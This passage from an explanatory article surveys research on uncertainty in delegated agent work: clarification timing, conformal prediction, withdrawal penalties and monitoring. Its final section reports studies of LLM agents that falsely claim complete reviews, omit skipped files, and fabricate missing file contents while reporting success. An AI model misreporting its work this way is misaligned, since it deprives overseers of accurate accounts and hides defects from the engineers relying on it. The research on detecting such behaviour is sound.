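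*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* uses a simpler rule. At each step the model states its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action, and asks for clarification when that doubt reaches a threshold. This avoids bothering the engineer with doubts she can't resolve, but the threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be.

### Asking before the answer is too late

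In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses value as an agent works. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require software tools. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to deliver, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use.

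| Missing | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. An agent therefore needs to ask about the goal before it starts work or very soon after. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a bound on a question's value, which falls at least in proportion to the share of the agent's actions that already depend on the missing fact. If half of the actions depend on whether the limit covers the mobile app, the engineer's $20 question is worth at most $10.

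Gulati and colleagues also conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results only partly support this. Late information about inputs seemed to do harm, while late information about goals made almost no difference. In a set of software repairs, supplying a missing rule at the 90% point still raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68. Some of these figures come from very few tasks, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

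When the agents could decide whether to ask, they mostly asked late or not at all. Each agent worked through 100 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, with the first coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with the first coming on average 50% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A delegator can avoid some of this delay by requiring every bid to list the agent's doubts about the goal, so that they come up before any work is done.

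### Robots that ask for help

To calculate the value of a question, an agent needs probabilities it can trust. If it lacks them but has a record of similar past cases, it can use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model.

In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

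The cutoff comes from past scenarios in which someone has labelled the right action. Suppose there are 19 scenarios and the robot should succeed 90% of the time. The cutoff is then the 18th highest probability that the model gave to a right action, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the cutoff is 0.15, the robot drops any option below 0.15. It asks when its options are at 0.6 and 0.4, because both remain, and acts when they are at 0.9 and 0.1, because only one does.

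If new scenarios come from the same mix as the old ones, the right action will be among the remaining options at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. In kitchen scenarios, the planner needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters whatever they stood for. (Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled scenarios and a slightly stricter cutoff, so that the guarantee would very probably hold for that particular set.)

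The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks. When a real robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them. The guarantee is also an average. If one scenario in ten is unusual, a robot could be right in 95% of ordinary scenarios and 45% of unusual ones and still reach 90% overall.

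Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The method therefore handles doubt about what to do, but not about whether the agent can do it. An agent that knows it has to fix a timing error, but can't, would have only one option left, so it wouldn't ask.

Tasks with many steps are harder because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat a whole sequence of steps as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to maintain for language-model agents, partly because nobody may know whether a step was right until the task ends. Delegators also rarely have records of hundreds of past repairs with the right action marked at every step.

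*From Debate to Decision* (2026) extends the method to groups. It averages the probabilities that several models state after a debate, keeps the answers above a conformal cutoff, and passes the question to a person unless exactly one answer remains. On eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, this would have caught 81.9% of the cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer by the third round. Simpler rules based on a single confidence score can catch as many, according to the paper, but the conformal version also gives the person a short list of alternatives and has a guarantee that holds if the debate always stops after the same round.

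But reading other agents' answers can break the guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) sets the cutoff while a model answers alone, then lets the model see other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, the right answer stayed among the remaining options 74% of the time instead of 90%. For one group of low-confidence questions, the figure fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average was still 76%. A delegator who monitored only the average would have missed most of that drop. She should set the cutoff from cases where the agent worked under the same conditions as in use, including any messages it will read from others.

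### When the delegator needs a new estimate

A new estimate is useful if it could change what the delegator does. The minimum chance of success she should accept usually falls once work begins, because she can't recover what she has already spent. Suppose a finished job is worth $100, the work costs $60, and a failure does no further damage. She should start only if the chance of success is above 0.6. After she has spent $30, with $30 left to spend, she should continue as long as the chance is above 0.3. If the agent's estimate was 0.65 at the start and is now 0.45, she should let it continue, even though she wouldn't have hired it at 0.45.

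If another agent could start again from scratch with a 0.7 chance of success at a cost of $65, hiring it would be worth $5 on average, and she should switch once the first agent's chance falls below 0.35. An update from 0.40 to 0.30 would therefore change her decision, but one from 0.65 to 0.60 would not.

Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make a delegator reconsider an assignment. Some come from outside the work: the delegator changes the specification or cancels the task, a service the agent relies on goes down or becomes more expensive, a more urgent task arrives, or a security system flags something harmful. Others come from the work itself, such as a failed check on an intermediate result, slow progress, overspending or an agent that stops responding. An agent should include a new estimate when it reports any of these events. Changing the specification also changes what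 counts as success, so the old 65% estimate refers to a different job.

Reporting a confidence number after every step would be simpler, but the number has to track the outcome. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues found that it barely did so midway through web research. Combining stated confidence with four measures based on token probabilities predicted failure no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

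They found that letting the agent finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening during the run. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at half its jobs, and the delegator restarts half of them at the halfway point because of a signal that is no better than chance. This adds 25% more work, and the success rate stays at 50%. If she waits until the end, and the agent's confidence then flags 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, she again restarts half the jobs. This adds 50% more work but raises the success rate to 65%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the flagged jobs tend to be harder and more likely to fail again. Waiting is also a bad idea if the agent can do damage before it finishes.

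Other researchers are more optimistic about signals during the work. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) notes that a late step may depend on a much earlier one rather than on the step just before it. Its RUPA method maps these dependencies as a graph and passes uncertainty along them, so doubt about an early search result also lowers confidence in everything built on it. The paper reports that RUPA detects failures earlier than existing methods, and that agents get better results when they use its signal to guide their work. Li and colleagues tested simpler signals that don't use this structure, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

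An agent can also act on its doubts instead of reporting them. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a method that keeps each step's stated confidence, and the reasons for it, in the agent's memory, where they can make it more cautious later. When the agent is uncertain enough, it stops and uses those reasons to reconsider its next step. This doesn't take the delegator's attention, so false alarms matter less than they would if the agent messaged her. But reconsidering can't supply information that only she has, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to stop.

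### Handing the job back for a price

In Smith's contract net, bids were binding, though a manager could cancel a contract that was already partly complete. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, note that this was acceptable because the agents were cooperative and didn't mind losing the work they had done. For agents with separate interests, they propose contracts that either side can leave at any time by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The higher the penalty, the closer the contract is to binding.

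Such a contract can help both sides even when no binding contract would. In their example, the delegator may later find another worker at any price from 0 to 100, and the worker may later find another client who pays anything from 0 to 110, with all values equally likely. The delegator expects to pay 50 if she waits, and the worker expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. They can still agree on 52.5 if the delegator can withdraw by paying a penalty of 30 and the worker by paying 20.

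| | Delegator expects to pay | Worker expects to earn |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Contract with penalties | 45.8 | 61.7 |

Both do better because they can take an unusually good outside offer and otherwise keep the contract. Any outside offer above 72.5 would beat the contract after the penalty, but the worker leaves only for 87 or more. It waits because the delegator might withdraw first, in which case the worker would receive 30 instead of paying 20. Sandholm and Lesser prove that these contracts can benefit both sides despite this behaviour. However, when both parties want to end a contract, each may wait for the other to do it.

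Their model concerns outside offers, but they also mention failing resources and improved estimates as reasons to withdraw. An agent could bid based on a rough estimate, make a careful one only if it wins, and withdraw if the job looks bad. The losing bidders would then not have to read the code in detail.

Consider a worker that earns $100 if it succeeds and pays a fine of $50 if it fails. Halfway through, it finds that its chance of success is only 0.2, and finishing would cost it another $20. Its expected result from carrying on is

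```
0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $50 − $20 = −$40
```

The agent should withdraw if the penalty is below $40. With no penalty, an agent could bid for every job and hand back any that turned out to be difficult, so the confidence it stated beforehand would mean little. With a penalty above $40, it would carry on with a job it expects to fail. A sensible penalty equals what the withdrawal costs the delegator. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent that defaults may have to cover the difference in price if the delegator has to auction the job again. Lesser and a co-author (2011) let the two sides negotiate the penalty along with the price.

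### Watching the work and reassigning it

A preset penalty deals with an agent that knows it is failing and admits it. Tomašev and colleagues also plan for agents that don't notice or don't admit failure, by having the two sides agree before work starts on how often the worker reports and what the delegator may inspect. The delegator may look only at the final result or also follow the intermediate steps, which uses more resources but suits long or critical tasks. To check progress, the delegator can ask the agent for its status or watch for changes in shared files. If the worker passes part of the job to another agent, the worker monitors that agent and sends the delegator a signed report.

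The response to a problem depends mainly on whether the work is reversible. If part of the task fails and nothing permanent has happened, software can reassign it automatically. If the failure is critical and irreversible, the system should stop the work at once or call a person. The contract can name a backup agent to take over if the first misses a checkpoint. It should also entitle the worker to compensation if the delegator cancels.

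Reassigning a job too readily may send it back and forth between agents that are barely qualified for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose waiting periods before an agent can bid again and fees that rise with repeated reassignment. Their framework is an untested design, and they don't specify how large the fees should be.

### Do agents admit what they left undone?

Withdrawal contracts and progress reports fail if an agent can pass off unfinished work as finished. In the last example, suppose handing the job back costs the worker $20, while bad work earns the full $100 if nobody notices and brings the $50 fine if somebody does. If the chance of being caught is d and finishing badly costs almost nothing, hiding the failure earns 100(1 − d) − 50d dollars on average. The worker therefore does better by hiding the failure than by handing the job back if d is below 0.8.

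Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how truthfully agents report unfinished work when they have no such incentive and nobody has put obstacles in their way. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Each set of files fitted into every model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. The table shows the share of all runs with each result, for four of the models and for all 12.

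| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The agents missed at least one file in about two thirds of the runs, and in 80% of those they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the missed files. Opus 5 admitted missing files in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-sol did so in 3 of 59. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these categories, so some labels may be wrong, but the researchers took the list of missed files from the agents' recorded actions.

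Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. They missed more because they left files unopened, not because of the claim. But the claim removed the warning that would have led the engineer to check those files.

A false report of success can also be an honest mistake. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents used simulated personal apps, and a program checked the resulting database. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success, with rates for individual models ranging from 13% to 89%. Some of those agents may have been overconfident and believed that they had succeeded. That explanation fits the file reviews less well, because the agent's own record showed which files it had opened. But the record doesn't prove that the agent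 intended to mislead, because it may have just written the kind of summary that usually follows a review.

An agent that hits an obstacle may make up a result instead of reporting the problem. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles such as a failed download. Some agents made up the contents of the missing file, saved it and reported success. The paper found this kind of concealment in all 11 agents.

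The developers treat such reports as faults. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe the models' tests and known problems. It also acknowledges there that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour found.

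Asking a second model to read the final report is a weak safeguard. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models acting as judges took confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete. The engineer can instead set up the software that runs the agent to record which files the agent opened, which tests it ran and how they ended, and to attach that list to the final report. Smyth and colleagues computed their file counts this way, without using a model's judgment. The agent may not have read every opened file carefully, but the list would show her which files it never opened.
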